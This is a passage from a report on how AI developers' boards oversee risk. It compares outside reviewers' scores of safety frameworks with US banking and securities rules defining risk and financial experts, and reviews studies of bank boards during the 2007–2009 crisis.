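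The institute assesses board oversight under another area, safety frameworks. For this area, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, though its own panel did the grading. When the two organisations agree that boards have a weak role, they are therefore relying partly on the same evidence.

Outside reviewers don't always agree. SaferAI's researchers scored Meta's framework slightly higher than Google DeepMind's, 21% to 20%, while the institute's panel preferred Google DeepMind's. The researchers attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since other reviewers also consider things like published safety research. The disagreement hardly matters for assessing the companies' boards, because both scored zero on SaferAI's board criterion.

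The Future of Life Institute's reviewers worked from newer frameworks than SaferAI's researchers did. The table lists the scores for a board committee in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* alongside the institute's notes on what the frameworks contained by June 2026.

| Developer | Score for a board committee | Board's role in the framework, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | A board committee may reverse decisions |
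| Naver | 90% | Not covered |
| Anthropic | 25% | Board and trust receive reports and must approve some of them |
| Microsoft | 10% | Not covered |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | No board risk or audit committee named |
| Meta | 0% | Board oversees compliance, with no stated power over releases |
| xAI | 0% | No oversight body identified |

Anthropic's entry shows how slowly such reviews reflect changes. SaferAI's researchers scored its May 2025 policy, before the company set up its safety and risk committee. The institute's notes on the April 2026 policy mention the board and the trust but no committee. SaferAI's researchers scored only frameworks, so under their method Anthropic would get no credit for the committee until it wrote the committee into its policy. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so other scores may have changed too.

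The reviewers' recommendations concern power and procedure, and none of the main ones to the nine companies addresses who should be a director. The reviewers want Google DeepMind to settle who makes decisions, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits, because it remains unclear which internal body could halt a release against executives' wishes. They want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the internal group that recommends safeguards.

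The panel leans towards technical knowledge. Five of the seven reviewers are academics who work on AI, one directs an AI governance institute at Oxford and one founded a youth advocacy group. The institute that appointed the panel says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Their published biographies mention no experience of running a corporate risk department or sitting on a corporate board. They are well placed to judge whether a developer tested its model properly, but perhaps less able to judge whether a board would stand up to a chief executive.

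The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asked companies one good question about competence, though it concerned the people who investigate whistleblowers' reports, not directors. It asked how these investigators get technical help. The options included having AI experts on the investigating team, consulting the company's own experts in confidence, keeping standing agreements with outside consultants, and having a budget to hire outside experts without management's approval.

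The same options would suit a risk committee. They differ in whether the committee has technical knowledge itself or can get it, and in whether it gets that knowledge from the people it scrutinizes or from elsewhere.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual structures and readily explain them. Most other leading American developers belong to large companies whose boards also oversee advertising, office software or rockets, and the developers' safety frameworks contain very little about those boards.

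Google DeepMind's safety framework became vaguer over time about who reviews safety decisions. SaferAI compared two versions. The earlier one named three internal councils that might review these decisions, while the later one referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils were part of Google's management, so they were no substitute for a board committee, but an outsider could at least have asked who sat on them.

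Meta moved the other way. Its earlier framework scored zero on SaferAI's criterion, but the April 2026 version would probably earn a few marks because it says the board oversees product and regulatory compliance. Meta still has not specified what the board can do about a particular model, and overseeing compliance is narrower than overseeing risk, since a company can release a dangerous model without breaking any law.

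Microsoft is the oddest case because it scored only 10% for board oversight despite scoring 90% for describing its governance, the highest of the twelve, and 75% for making named senior executives responsible for risks. Its framework also falls under the company's general corporate governance, including independent internal audit. Microsoft discloses a lot about which managers handle AI risk but almost nothing about which directors check on them.

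xAI's framework dates from August 2025, and SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. The framework identified no oversight body even when xAI was independent. Since the purchase, the board at the top of the company has been that of SpaceX, a maker of rockets and satellites. Directors there may know a good deal about risk from launching people into space, but the framework gives no sign of whether anyone on the board is responsible for AI.

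Companies usually describe their boards outside their safety frameworks, however. Listed American companies such as Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta and Microsoft send shareholders a proxy statement before each annual meeting, in which they explain the board's role in overseeing risk and the experience that qualifies each director. SaferAI did not score these filings, and its notes on board oversight cite only the frameworks. A zero in the table therefore does not show that these companies lack a committee responsible for AI.

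A reader of the proxy statements should check which committee oversees AI and what a director's claimed expertise in "technology" or "risk" refers to. If the audit committee oversees AI, its members were probably chosen for their knowledge of accounting, and they will have to divide their time between AI and the financial statements. The company writes the descriptions of directors' expertise itself, and "technology" could cover both someone who ran a software business and someone who has tested AI models for dangerous abilities.

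### Advice on membership

Specialists considered who should oversee AI developers before most of these committees existed. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) wrote *How to design an AI ethics board* for companies that wanted a group, separate from the board of directors, to promote ethical behaviour. Microsoft already had a committee that advised its leaders on AI, and a review committee at DeepMind had played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

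Boards at two other companies had failed badly. Google closed an advisory council a week after announcing it because of protests about some of its members. At Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, nine of the eleven ethics board members resigned when the company announced plans for armed drones in schools without consulting them. Lack of knowledge wasn't the problem in either case.

Schuett and colleagues describe six jobs that such a group could do: advise the directors, oversee releases and publications, support risk assessments, review the company's risk management, interpret its ethical principles and receive whistleblowers' reports. Each job requires different expertise. Members helping with a risk assessment might point out risks missing from a list or try to get past a model's safety filter, which is largely technical work. Members reviewing the company's risk management would read its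 risk policies, interview the staff responsible and look for blind spots, such as a tendency to worry most about the latest failure.

Schuett and colleagues are pessimistic about an ethics board reviewing risk management. They say the work takes a "very specific type of expertise" that most members would not have, and more time than part-time members can give. They want companies to consider both problems when appointing members, and suggest that a board could commission an audit firm instead. They clearly regard reviewing risk management as a separate skill from dealing with AI ethics.

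They also argue that the group's advice will reduce risk only if the directors who receive it have expertise related to risk, supporting structures such as a chief risk officer, and the will to act. They don't list technical knowledge as a requirement. In their model, directors could get much of it from an independent ally inside the company, either an ethics board or an internal audit team.

Anthropic's committee has no AI specialist, so it fits that approach only if it has such an ally, because advice from the staff who built the AI model would not be independent. OpenAI's committee includes specialists, so it depends less on an ally, but they take up seats.

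An incompetent overseer can also do harm. Schuett and colleagues warn that if a company's teams rely on the ethics board to catch mistakes, they may assess risks less thoroughly themselves, which would be especially bad if the board can only check quickly for obvious errors. Similarly, engineers who expect a risk committee to examine their test results might take less care over them, while the directors on the committee assume that the engineers have already done the difficult analysis. Schuett and colleagues recommend that everyone be clear about what the board will and won't check, and that the company set incentives to match.

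### Agreement is not measurement

Specialists widely agree with much of this advice. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, many of SaferAI's criteria include practices that had broad support in a 2023 survey of expert opinion, whose lead author was also Schuett. But the survey recorded only opinions. The specialists may well be right, since they know the companies and have read about other industries, but most have never had the chance to see an AI developer's risk committee succeed or fail.

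Reviewers and specialists also tend to reuse the same ideas. Specialists borrow the risk committee from banks and other industries and recommend it to AI developers. SaferAI turned such recommendations into criteria and found that most developers fell short, and the Future of Life Institute then used the criteria and some of the evidence in its own grades. Each step is reasonable, but nobody in these works tested whether developers with a risk committee make safer decisions, or whether the members' knowledge makes a difference. SaferAI writes that better frameworks could substantially improve safety if their quality goes together with lower risk, and suggests that future work compare companies' commitments with their actual practice.

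Even with a good measure of safety, comparing the twelve companies would not settle whether committees improve it. Suppose OpenAI and Naver, the two whose frameworks described a committee, had the two best safety records. There are 66 ways to choose two companies from twelve, so this would happen by chance once in 66 cases even if committees had no effect. That would be decent evidence that something distinguishes these two companies, but it could just as well be their size, products or home country. The result would also provide no evidence about the committee members' competence, because the researchers did not record who sits on either committee.

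## How rules define a risk expert and a sector expert

Outside reviewers can give a developer the top score for its risk committee without checking who sits on it. Regulators of banks and listed companies have had to be more exact, because a company can't follow a rule to appoint an expert unless it knows who qualifies. American regulators have adopted definitions of an expert for accounting and for bank risk. They also proposed a definition for a wider group of banks and a related cybersecurity disclosure, but dropped both.

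None of these rules defines a sector expert. Sector experience appears only as a requirement about where a risk expert has worked, and technical knowledge hardly appears.

### The accounting expert

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, to make each company disclose whether the committee overseeing its accounts includes a financial expert.

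According to the text in OpenJurist's *Disclosure of audit committee financial expert*, Congress required the SEC to consider whether a person had learned the subject as a public accountant, an auditor, or a company's head of finance or accounting, or in a similar post.

The SEC's own definition is wider. It appears in eCFR's *Corporate governance*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations. An audit committee financial expert must have all five of these attributes:

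- an understanding of accounting principles and financial statements;
- the ability to assess how a company applies those principles to estimates, accruals and reserves;
- experience of preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating financial statements about as complex as the company's own, or of actively supervising people who do;
- an understanding of internal control over financial reporting;
- an understanding of what audit committees do.

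A person can acquire the attributes of an audit committee financial expert by working in finance or accounting, by actively supervising someone who does, by assessing how companies or accountants prepare financial statements, or through "other relevant experience", which the company must then briefly list. *Audit Committee Financial Expert Casts a Wide Net*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, notes that investment bankers, venture capital investors and stock analysts may qualify. A chief executive who closely supervised a finance chief may also qualify, even if they never prepared accounts.

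Three of the five attributes are kinds of understanding, one is an ability and only one is experience, so the SEC's written definition describes a skill. However, nobody tests candidates for it. The board decides whether one of its members qualifies, and it must either name that person in the annual report or explain why it has no expert. The title brings no extra duties or legal liability.

The candidate's experience need not come from the same industry. A carmaker's finance chief can be the financial expert at a software company, which is reasonable because both companies follow the same accounting principles. AI developers have no equivalent principles for judging whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's tests lacked some basic techniques as late as 2024. A definition of an AI risk expert that began with "an understanding of generally accepted principles" would therefore be hard to apply.

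### The bank risk expert

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required the largest banking groups to set up risk committees, each including a risk-management expert. The act requires this expert to have "experience in identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex firms" (quoted in Wishnick 2026, *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*). Congress left the details to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank and the groups' supervisor, which set them out in Regulation YY.

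The Fed's first draft resembled the SEC's definition. According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies and Foreign Banking Organizations* (2014), the draft would have required the expert to understand risk-management principles for banks and be able to assess their general application. The expert would also have needed experience developing risk-management practices, measuring risks and testing controls, gained in banking or, where relevant, at other financial companies.

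Several commenters thought the draft was too strict. They predicted a shortage of candidates, said no director could realistically meet every requirement, and argued that people also learn to manage risk in other fields. Some asked the Fed to use a definition closer to the SEC's, although the draft, like the SEC's definition, already covered understanding, ability and experience.

The Fed instead moved further from the SEC's definition by keeping the experience requirement and dropping the separate requirements for understanding and ability. When it made the same change for chief risk officers, the executives who run risk management day to day, it wrote that looking at experience and demonstrated ability was "a more reliable and objective method" of assessing a person than looking at their "subjective ability to understand" the principles.

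This is a good practical argument because a bank examiner can see from a career history whether somebody managed risk at a large insurer, and a second examiner will probably agree. Checking understanding would require some kind of test, and commenters pointed out that risk management was still developing its own standards of education and expertise. The argument is stronger for AI risk, which is a much younger field. But examiners can agree about a candidate's career and still be wrong about the candidate's judgement.

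The Fed also limited how much it expected a committee to know. Its draft would have had the committee approve a bank's risk-management practices, but after complaints that this was management's job, the Fed asked the committee to approve only the policies. Members should fully understand those policies and have "a general understanding" of the practices.

For an AI developer, meeting the Fed's standard would roughly mean knowing the safety framework thoroughly and knowing in outline how staff test models. In the invented report about biological weapons, the policy was clear enough. Staff had set a 60% threshold and the model scored 48%. But they had not tried hard enough to draw out what the model could do, and a committee could fully meet the Fed's standard and still miss that problem with their testing practice.

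Only one committee member needs the required experience. The Fed expects the others to understand the principles of risk management, and expects banks that pose more danger to the financial system to have more members with a deeper understanding. These expectations are in the Fed's explanation of the rule and are not requirements. Two commenters wanted the Fed to require training for committee members. The Fed said it supported training but did not think the benefits of requiring it justified the burden.

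The rule compensates for this through the chief risk officer, who must have the same kind of experience as the committee's expert, report directly to both the committee and the chief executive, and have a pay package consistent with an objective assessment of the bank's risks. The committee gets a report from this officer at least once a quarter. The Fed can therefore insist that a bank have both an experienced director and an experienced executive to whom that director has regular access.

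### Experience from any industry, or only from finance

The 2014 rule defined the expert differently depending on the banking group's size. At a group with $50 billion or more in assets, the expert's experience had to come from large, complex financial firms. Experience at a bank, securities dealer or insurer could count if it was relevant to the risks the group faced. At a listed group with between $10 billion and $50 billion in assets, the experience could come from outside finance. The Fed gave the example of an executive at a large non-financial company with "a high risk profile and above-average complexity".

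The version for smaller groups treats risk competence as transferable between industries, so someone who had managed the dangers of oil drilling could be the risk expert at a bank. The version for larger groups treats it as at least partly specific to finance.

The Fed adopted the looser wording in response to worries about a shortage of candidates, not because it had evidence that the skill transfers between industries. It relaxed the condition for smaller groups, whose failure would do less damage, and said that it did not expect their directors to have expertise comparable to that of directors at larger groups. If anything, this suggests that the Fed saw an outsider as an acceptable second choice.

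Most of the difference has since disappeared. The Federal Reserve Board's *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019) changed the size thresholds, and the Fed's risk-committee rules now begin at $50 billion. An older copy of the rule on LegalFix, a legal reference site, uses "large, complex firms" for the smaller American groups. The newer text on CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations and last checked this one in February 2026, uses "large, complex financial firms", as does the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) for American groups with $100 billion or more.

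The rule for one set of foreign banks still defines a risk expert in terms that aren't limited to one sector, according to eCFR's *Risk Committee Requirement for Foreign Banking Organizations* (text current to August 2026). These banks only have to certify once a year that a committee of their global board includes someone who meets that definition.

| Banks the rule covers | Where the expert's experience must come from |
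|---|---|
| American groups with $50 billion or more in assets | Large, complex financial firms |
| Foreign banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets | Large, complex firms in any industry |
| The largest foreign banks | Large, complex financial firms |

The Dodd-Frank Act's phrase is still "large, complex firms", which the Fed narrowed to financial firms. Someone drafting a rule for AI developers would also have to choose whether to require experience in the sector. Thousands of people have managed risk at a big bank, broker or insurer, but very few have done so at a large AI developer, so a strict sector requirement would make independent experts much harder to find.

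### A vague definition and a broad one

In October 2023, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures Americans' bank deposits and supervises many banks, tried to extend the idea to the banks it supervises with $10 billion or more in assets. Goodwin's *FDIC Proposes Guidelines Establishing Standards for Corporate Governance and Risk Management* (2023) reports that the FDIC's board approved the proposal by three votes to two.

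The proposal would have required each bank's risk committee to have a member "experienced in managing the risks of a firm" that matched the bank in size, business model, complexity and risk profile. *What's a Risk Expert?*, an article in the trade magazine Bank Director, said this "doesn't exactly nail it down". For example, it is unclear whether the firm had to be a bank. The proposal was stricter than the Fed's rule if a matching business model means taking deposits and making loans, but looser if similar size and complexity were enough.

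The magazine also quoted John Olert, a former group chief risk officer at the ratings firm Fitch, who thought that larger and more complex banks should have a director with specific risk-management skills. According to the magazine, few large banks had that experience on their boards.

The FDIC withdrew the proposal in March 2025, objecting in its announcement that the guidelines would have created "overly prescriptive and process-oriented expectations" for managers and directors. The objection was to the whole document, most of which did not concern the risk expert. The agency did not reject the idea that a committee should have a risk expert, but it has not replaced the definition.

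The Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors from the major economies agree on common standards, took a different approach in its 2015 principles for bank governance by setting expectations for the board as a whole. Directors should together have a balance of skills, diversity and expertise that suits the bank's size, complexity and risks. Relevant areas include financial analysis, information technology, regulation and risk management. The board's risk committee should include members with experience in risk-management issues and practices. The principles are guidance for supervisors and banks and are not legally binding.

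The Basel principles come closest of these texts to a skills matrix. They allow for a board in which one member understands computer systems and another understands credit losses. But they do not specify how much of either skill is enough, or whether the two members need to understand each other. Supervisors have to decide this for each bank, and European supervisors do so partly by assessing directors individually.

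### The cybersecurity expert that the SEC dropped

The closest an American regulator has come to asking for technical knowledge on boards was an SEC proposal in March 2022. According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings, a company would have had to disclose whether any director had expertise in cybersecurity, name that director and fully describe the expertise. No company would have had to appoint such a director. The SEC did not define the expertise but gave examples, such as past work in the field, a degree or certificate, and other relevant knowledge or skills.

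The SEC left the director expertise element out of the final cybersecurity rules it adopted in July 2023. IR Impact's *SEC adopts cyber-security rules without director expertise element* (2023) quotes the commission's explanation. Comments had persuaded the commission that managers design and run effective cybersecurity, and that "directors with broad-based skills in risk management and strategy often effectively oversee" managers' work.

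Companies must instead describe how the board oversees the risk, which committee is responsible and how it gets its information. They must also describe the relevant expertise of the managers in charge. The commissioners passed the rules as a package by three votes to two along party lines, according to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*.

The Fed wanted the risk expert at a large bank to have worked in finance, but the SEC thought that directors who were good at managing risk could oversee a technical subject without having worked in it. If the SEC is right, a committee like Anthropic's, with a drug company's chief executive and a former finance chief, has the skills it needs.

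The comments persuaded the SEC, but it did not measure how well such directors perform, and "often" allows for exceptions. Cybersecurity also differs from AI risk in that a company's managers and directors both want to keep intruders out, even if they disagree about how much to spend on it. An AI developer's managers want to release the model, and the abilities that make it valuable also make it dangerous. Directors who rely on managers for technical judgement about AI are therefore relying on people with a much stronger interest in the answer.

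A new federal requirement to disclose directors' AI expertise looks unlikely for now. *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), a November review by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that SEC staff appear to be going through the commission's non-financial disclosure rules line by line to remove requirements they think immaterial or too prescriptive. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, wants to leave corporate governance standards to the states. The definition of the accounting expert is among the rules under review, but Congress required that disclosure by law, so the SEC cannot abolish it on its own. The firm doubts that all of these changes will outlast the current administration.

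### What AI rules ask of directors

AI rules assign responsibility for oversight but do not define competence for the people who carry it out.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice is the more detailed of the two main examples. A developer that signs it can meet its oversight duty by assigning the job to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another "suitable" independent body. A small company may assign it to one director. The code does not define "suitable". Its other requirements cover how work is divided between executives, auditors and the oversight body, and whether those responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

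The code is much more specific about the people who test models. Evaluation teams should combine technical expertise with knowledge of the field where the harm would occur, and the code gives examples of suitable qualifications, including research and practical work in a relevant field. For a test on biological weapons, that means people who understand both language models and biology. The code does not require either kind of knowledge from the directors who read the results.

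California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires less of the board. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes the internal governance practices they use to ensure they follow it. A developer could satisfy this with a board committee or a committee of managers. Developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors accused of wrongdoing in a report do not receive it. The law does not require any recipient to be able to tell a serious report from a trivial one.

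The lack of a legal definition of expertise leaves the choice of directors to the companies. This has advantages, because a definition written in 2025 might have fixed the wrong skills in law, and a developer can replace an unsuitable director faster than lawmakers can amend a statute. But it also gives a regulator little basis for objecting when a committee is plainly unqualified.

### Trying the definitions on real committees

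The Fed's rules don't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic because neither is a bank. But the phrase "large, complex firms" can cover any kind of company, so applying it to their boards shows who would count as a risk expert under a definition based on past jobs.

Anthropic's committee would pass easily, because Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell both resemble the Fed's own example of a suitable executive from outside finance.

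OpenAI's committee would have a harder time passing. Its two AI specialists, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, would not help, because neither has managed the risks of a large firm. Paul Nakasone managed very serious risks at the National Security Agency, but it is not a firm, so he would fail on a literal reading. Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer, has the best claim, and the committee would probably pass because of her.

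A committee with no knowledge of AI would pass in the same way. Banking regulators could leave out technical knowledge because a career in financial risk usually supplies some of it. For example, someone who has managed a bank's loan losses has had to learn what makes borrowers default. Narasimhan has learned a great deal about how drugs fail but may know little about how language models fail.

The wording also leaves unclear whether the Anthropic trustee Ben Bernanke would qualify. He chaired the Fed when it first proposed these rules, and few people have dealt with a larger financial risk. But a central bank is not obviously a "firm" either, and his job was to contain the failures of other institutions.

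A definition of this kind can also admit people who are bad at the job. The Fed requires experience of managing risk but does not require the person to have managed it well, so the heads of risk at a bank that collapsed and a bank that survived both have the required experience. A nominating committee would presumably ask about the collapse, though, and the Fed expects a bank to be able to show that the experience is relevant.

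Suppose 30 of 100 candidates are good at judging risk. Of those 30, 24 have held a senior risk job, but so have 35 of the other 70. A rule requiring such a job would admit 59 people, of whom 24, or 41%, are good at judging risk. That is better than the 30% expected from choosing at random, but most of the people admitted would lack the skill, and the rule would exclude six who have it. If only seven of the other 70 had held such a job, 77% of those admitted would be good at judging risk. The value of the rule depends on how often employers promote people with poor judgement into senior risk jobs and keep them there, and none of these regulators published an estimate of that.

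Definitions of independence have a similar weakness. Under the Fed's rule, the chair of an American bank's risk committee must not have worked for the company, or have an immediate relative who was a senior executive there, in the previous three years. The chair must also count as independent under stock-market rules. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, so he would pass the employment test. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar would also have passed it while he was an Anthropic trustee, because the test covers past jobs and Anthropic only gave him a job later.

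### Whose risk the expert manages

Wishnick, who teaches law at Georgetown University, raises a different objection to the Fed's rule, that even a director skilled at managing risk may have learned to manage it for the wrong people.

Wishnick argues that by requiring experience in risk management, the Fed may bring shareholders' priorities onto risk committees that were meant to restrain them. Shareholders keep the profits when a bank's gamble pays off, but when it fails badly, they lose only their shares, and the deposit insurance fund, other banks and the public bear much of the rest. Shareholders therefore rationally want a bank to take more risk than is good for society, and more still when it is already close to failure. Congress created the risk committees to protect the financial system from this excessive risk-taking, but the risk management profession grew up over the past few decades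 around the aim of taking the best risks from the shareholders' point of view.

He accepts that experience can help a director challenge managers credibly, but concludes that "though expertise may be necessary, it is far from sufficient". The claim about professional culture is the weaker part of the case, because he cites interviews consistent with it but does not compare the decisions of directors from a risk-management background with those of other directors.

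He has firmer evidence about what banks tell their committees to do. He read the risk committee charters of the 16 largest banking groups under the Fed's rules, those with at least $250 billion in assets. Ten did not mention the safety and soundness of the bank or the stability of the financial system. JPMorgan Chase's charter, one of the exceptions, gives the committee a duty to seek to preserve the safety and soundness of the group's insured banks.

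The problem is at least as serious for AI developers, because most people harmed by an engineered disease would own no shares in the company whose model helped make it. The former insurer in the invented report could add up the risk of a year's releases equally well for the shareholders or for the public, and reach different conclusions about whether to go ahead. Her qualifications don't determine whose risk she counts, so a developer that wants her to include harm to the public has to write that into the committee's charter.

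## What studies of bank boards found

Wishnick fears that a director who is good at managing risk may use that skill to take more risk on the shareholders' behalf. Researchers could look for this in banks because the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 hit hundreds of them at almost the same time and hurt some far more than others.

Banks are also easy to measure. Their losses are in money, regulators collect their accounts in a standard form, and a listed bank has a share price every trading day. Listed American companies publish short biographies of their directors each year, so a researcher can note who sat on a bank's board in 2006 and see what happened to the bank in 2008.

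The researchers counted the jobs and degrees listed in directors' biographies, but none tested what directors knew or how well they judged risk. They used sector experience, meaning a past job in finance, as a proxy for understanding finance, which is a bank's version of technical knowledge. Managing risk is a different job, and most of these studies did not count it separately.

### Directors with a background in finance

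Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, studied American banks with more than $1 billion in assets from 2003 to 2008, between 193 and 322 banks each year. They counted an independent director as a financial expert if the person worked or had worked for a bank or another financial company, invested professionally, held a job such as treasurer or accountant elsewhere, or taught finance, accounting, economics or business. Even under this wide definition, experts made up only 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and more than a fifth of the banks had none. Only 12% of the experts were commercial bankers.

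Before the crisis, banks with a higher proportion of experts on their boards had more volatile share prices. Among the larger half of the banks, those with a higher proportion of experts also had less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Shares in banks with a higher proportion of experts did better than others in 2006 but worse in 2007 and 2008. A one-standard-deviation increase in that proportion (roughly the typical gap between a bank and the average) went with a further 5% drop in shareholders' returns, compared with an average drop of 40%.

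That effect is modest. In the full sample, it disappeared once the researchers accounted for each bank's property loans, reliance on deposits and mortgage-backed securities (bonds that pay out from a pool of home loans), but it remained among the larger half of banks. Minton and colleagues suggest that experts may have been more common at banks with a lot of property lending, though they found no link when they tested this directly on commercial banks.

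The published version, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014), kept the main pattern. Banks whose boards had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis, performed slightly better at the time and performed much worse afterwards. The researchers found that these results were not driven by powerful chief executives picking compliant experts to approve what they already wanted to do. They conclude that the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders until the crisis came, which is close to what Wishnick's argument predicts.

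Board independence and expertise were almost uncorrelated, and they had different effects. In the 2010 draft, banks with more independent directors had steadier share prices before the crisis but did not consistently do better or worse during it. They were also more likely to receive money from the government's rescue fund. This is hard to interpret, since a bank might take the money because it was weak or because the money was cheap.

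### German supervisory boards

A German study, Hau and Thum's *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (2009), seems to contradict the American one. It compared Germany's 29 largest banks, 13 of which were mainly state-owned. Large German companies have a separate supervisory board that oversees the managers, and at the state-owned banks, politicians and senior officials held many of the seats on it.

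Hau and Thum scored 593 supervisory board members on 14 yes-or-no questions. Three were about degrees in business or economics, six about experience in finance and five about management. Among the owners' representatives, 37% at private banks and 14% at state-owned banks had worked in a bank. The figures for experience in American financial markets, where the crisis began, were 21% and 3%.

None of the 14 questions was about managing risk. A trader who had worked for the same bank in New York after 1990 would have earned full marks for finance. The former insurer in the invented report would have earned no marks for finance unless she had also worked in a bank or in the markets. Experience at the same bank also counted as competence, although Hau and Thum concede that it may make a director less independent.

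Hau and Thum then added up the losses and write-downs that 25 of the banks reported between January 2007 and September 2008. After allowing for size, the state-owned banks lost two to three times as much as the private ones. (They describe some of the same estimates as 73% to 110% more, but they measured losses on a logarithmic scale, where those figures mean 2.1 to 3 times as much.) Banks whose supervisory boards had more experience in finance lost less.

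Hau and Thum used the number of politicians and officials on each board to argue that weak boards caused the losses. Governments decide that number, so it should not depend on how much risk the bank's managers were planning to take. If boards with more of these members have less financial experience and their banks lose more, poor oversight is a plausible cause. But this argument works only if these members affect losses solely through their lack of financial experience.

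State ownership could easily raise losses in other ways. Hau and Thum ruled out one of these, low executive pay, because pay was only about 10% below the private banks' level. They also mention a theory that some state-owned banks had no profitable business and bought risky investments to make up for it. The public owners of the Landesbanken, the big regional state banks, had already put in almost €9 billion of new capital between 1991 and 2005.

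### Fifteen years later

Germany changed its law in 2009 to require that a bank's supervisory board as a whole have the knowledge, skills and experience it needs. In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) scored the boards again using the same 14 questions. Only 17 of the original banks were left, because the others had closed or merged. Most boards scored slightly higher than in 2008, but the ranking had hardly changed and the state-owned banks were still well behind. The researchers blame the law's soft wording, and note that the regulator has rejected very few candidates since 2010.

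They also list about 16 later studies from other countries and say that the vast majority found a significant link between competence and performance. The list is less reassuring than this summary suggests, partly because it leaves out Minton and colleagues, who found the opposite for American banks. Many of the studies also measure success by profit, which can rise because a bank is taking more risk. In the entry for a study of 20 Chinese banks, finance experience is associated with better results, but management experience and education are associated with worse ones. In an entry on American banks, directors' finance experience is associated with more bad loans and lower returns.

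Hau and colleagues begin with Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that nearly ran out of cash in 2023. In 2015 it had made Severin Schwan, the head of the drug company Roche, vice-chairman of its board, and its directors also included a Silicon Valley entrepreneur known for self-driving cars. This is uncomfortably similar to Anthropic's committee, where the head of Novartis holds one of two seats. But it is only one case, and the bank's troubles came years after the appointments, so it can't show whether a banker in Schwan's place would have done better.

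### Whom the chief risk officer reports to

Directors can also get expertise from an executive whose job is risk. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) covers 372 American banks. For 85 of them, mostly large, it also identifies whether the chief risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive. Banks where the officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and profits from July 2007 to the end of 2008. Banks where the officer reported to the chief executive did worse than the others.

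Aebi and colleagues reason that a chief executive wants growth, while the chief risk officer is there to limit the risk the bank takes to achieve it. If the risk officer answers only to the chief executive, the chief executive can overrule the officer without the directors hearing of the disagreement. The researchers also recorded what share of directors had been executives at a bank or insurer, but they emphasize their result on the reporting line. Most of their other measures of how a bank governed risk had no significant link to the bank's performance.

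*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) measured something similar for 72 large American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. It opens with a remark by Ben Bernanke, now one of Anthropic's trustees, that senior managers at some firms had not realised how many ways their firms were exposed to subprime mortgages. A strong central risk function is supposed to catch such exposures.

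Four of the six parts of their index are about the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, whether he or she is among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The fifth is whether the board committee responsible for risk has at least one independent member with experience in banking or finance, which was true only about 31% of the time. The sixth is whether that committee met more often than average.

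Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and smaller share price crashes during it. Ellul and Yerramilli measured crashes by averaging a bank's losses on the worst 5% of trading days in each year. From 1995 to 2010, the average bank lost 4.7% on such a day. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index went with a loss 5% to 13% smaller, depending on the method, so a bank would lose about 4.1% to 4.4%. The pre-crisis index gave a similar figure of 11% for the crisis years, but the researchers advise caution about the size of that estimate.

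This evidence supports having a strong risk function, and a director's finance experience is only a small part of that. Examined separately, finance experience across the whole board was associated with a weaker index. Ellul and Yerramilli interpret this as a sign that boards without financiers build strong controls as a substitute. The finding could equally mean that directors who know finance trust their own judgement and see less need for a powerful risk officer.

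### Risk committees and bank risk

The Fed's Regulation YY requires large banks to have a risk committee, on the assumption that the committee will restrain the bank. *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2021) questioned that assumption. If a bank mostly makes ordinary loans, its risks show up in its accounts, which the audit committee already checks. A bank that trades derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, must forecast how much it could lose, and there is no standard rulebook for doing so. A risk committee checks that those forecasts are reliable so the rest of the board can use them.

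On this theory, a good committee does not necessarily make a bank safer. Directors who trust the numbers may decide that the bank can bear more risk, and shareholders may want them to. A committee also has drawbacks, since the other directors may stop paying attention to risk, and its members may form a clique that shares less information with them.

Before the law required banks to have risk committees, larger banks and those with more complex business or more trading were more likely to have one. In 2006, 34 of the 95 banks with more than $10 billion in assets had a risk committee. Stulz and colleagues found no sign that these 34 performed better from 2007 to 2009 or carried less risk than the other banks. The only significant difference was that their share prices were more volatile.

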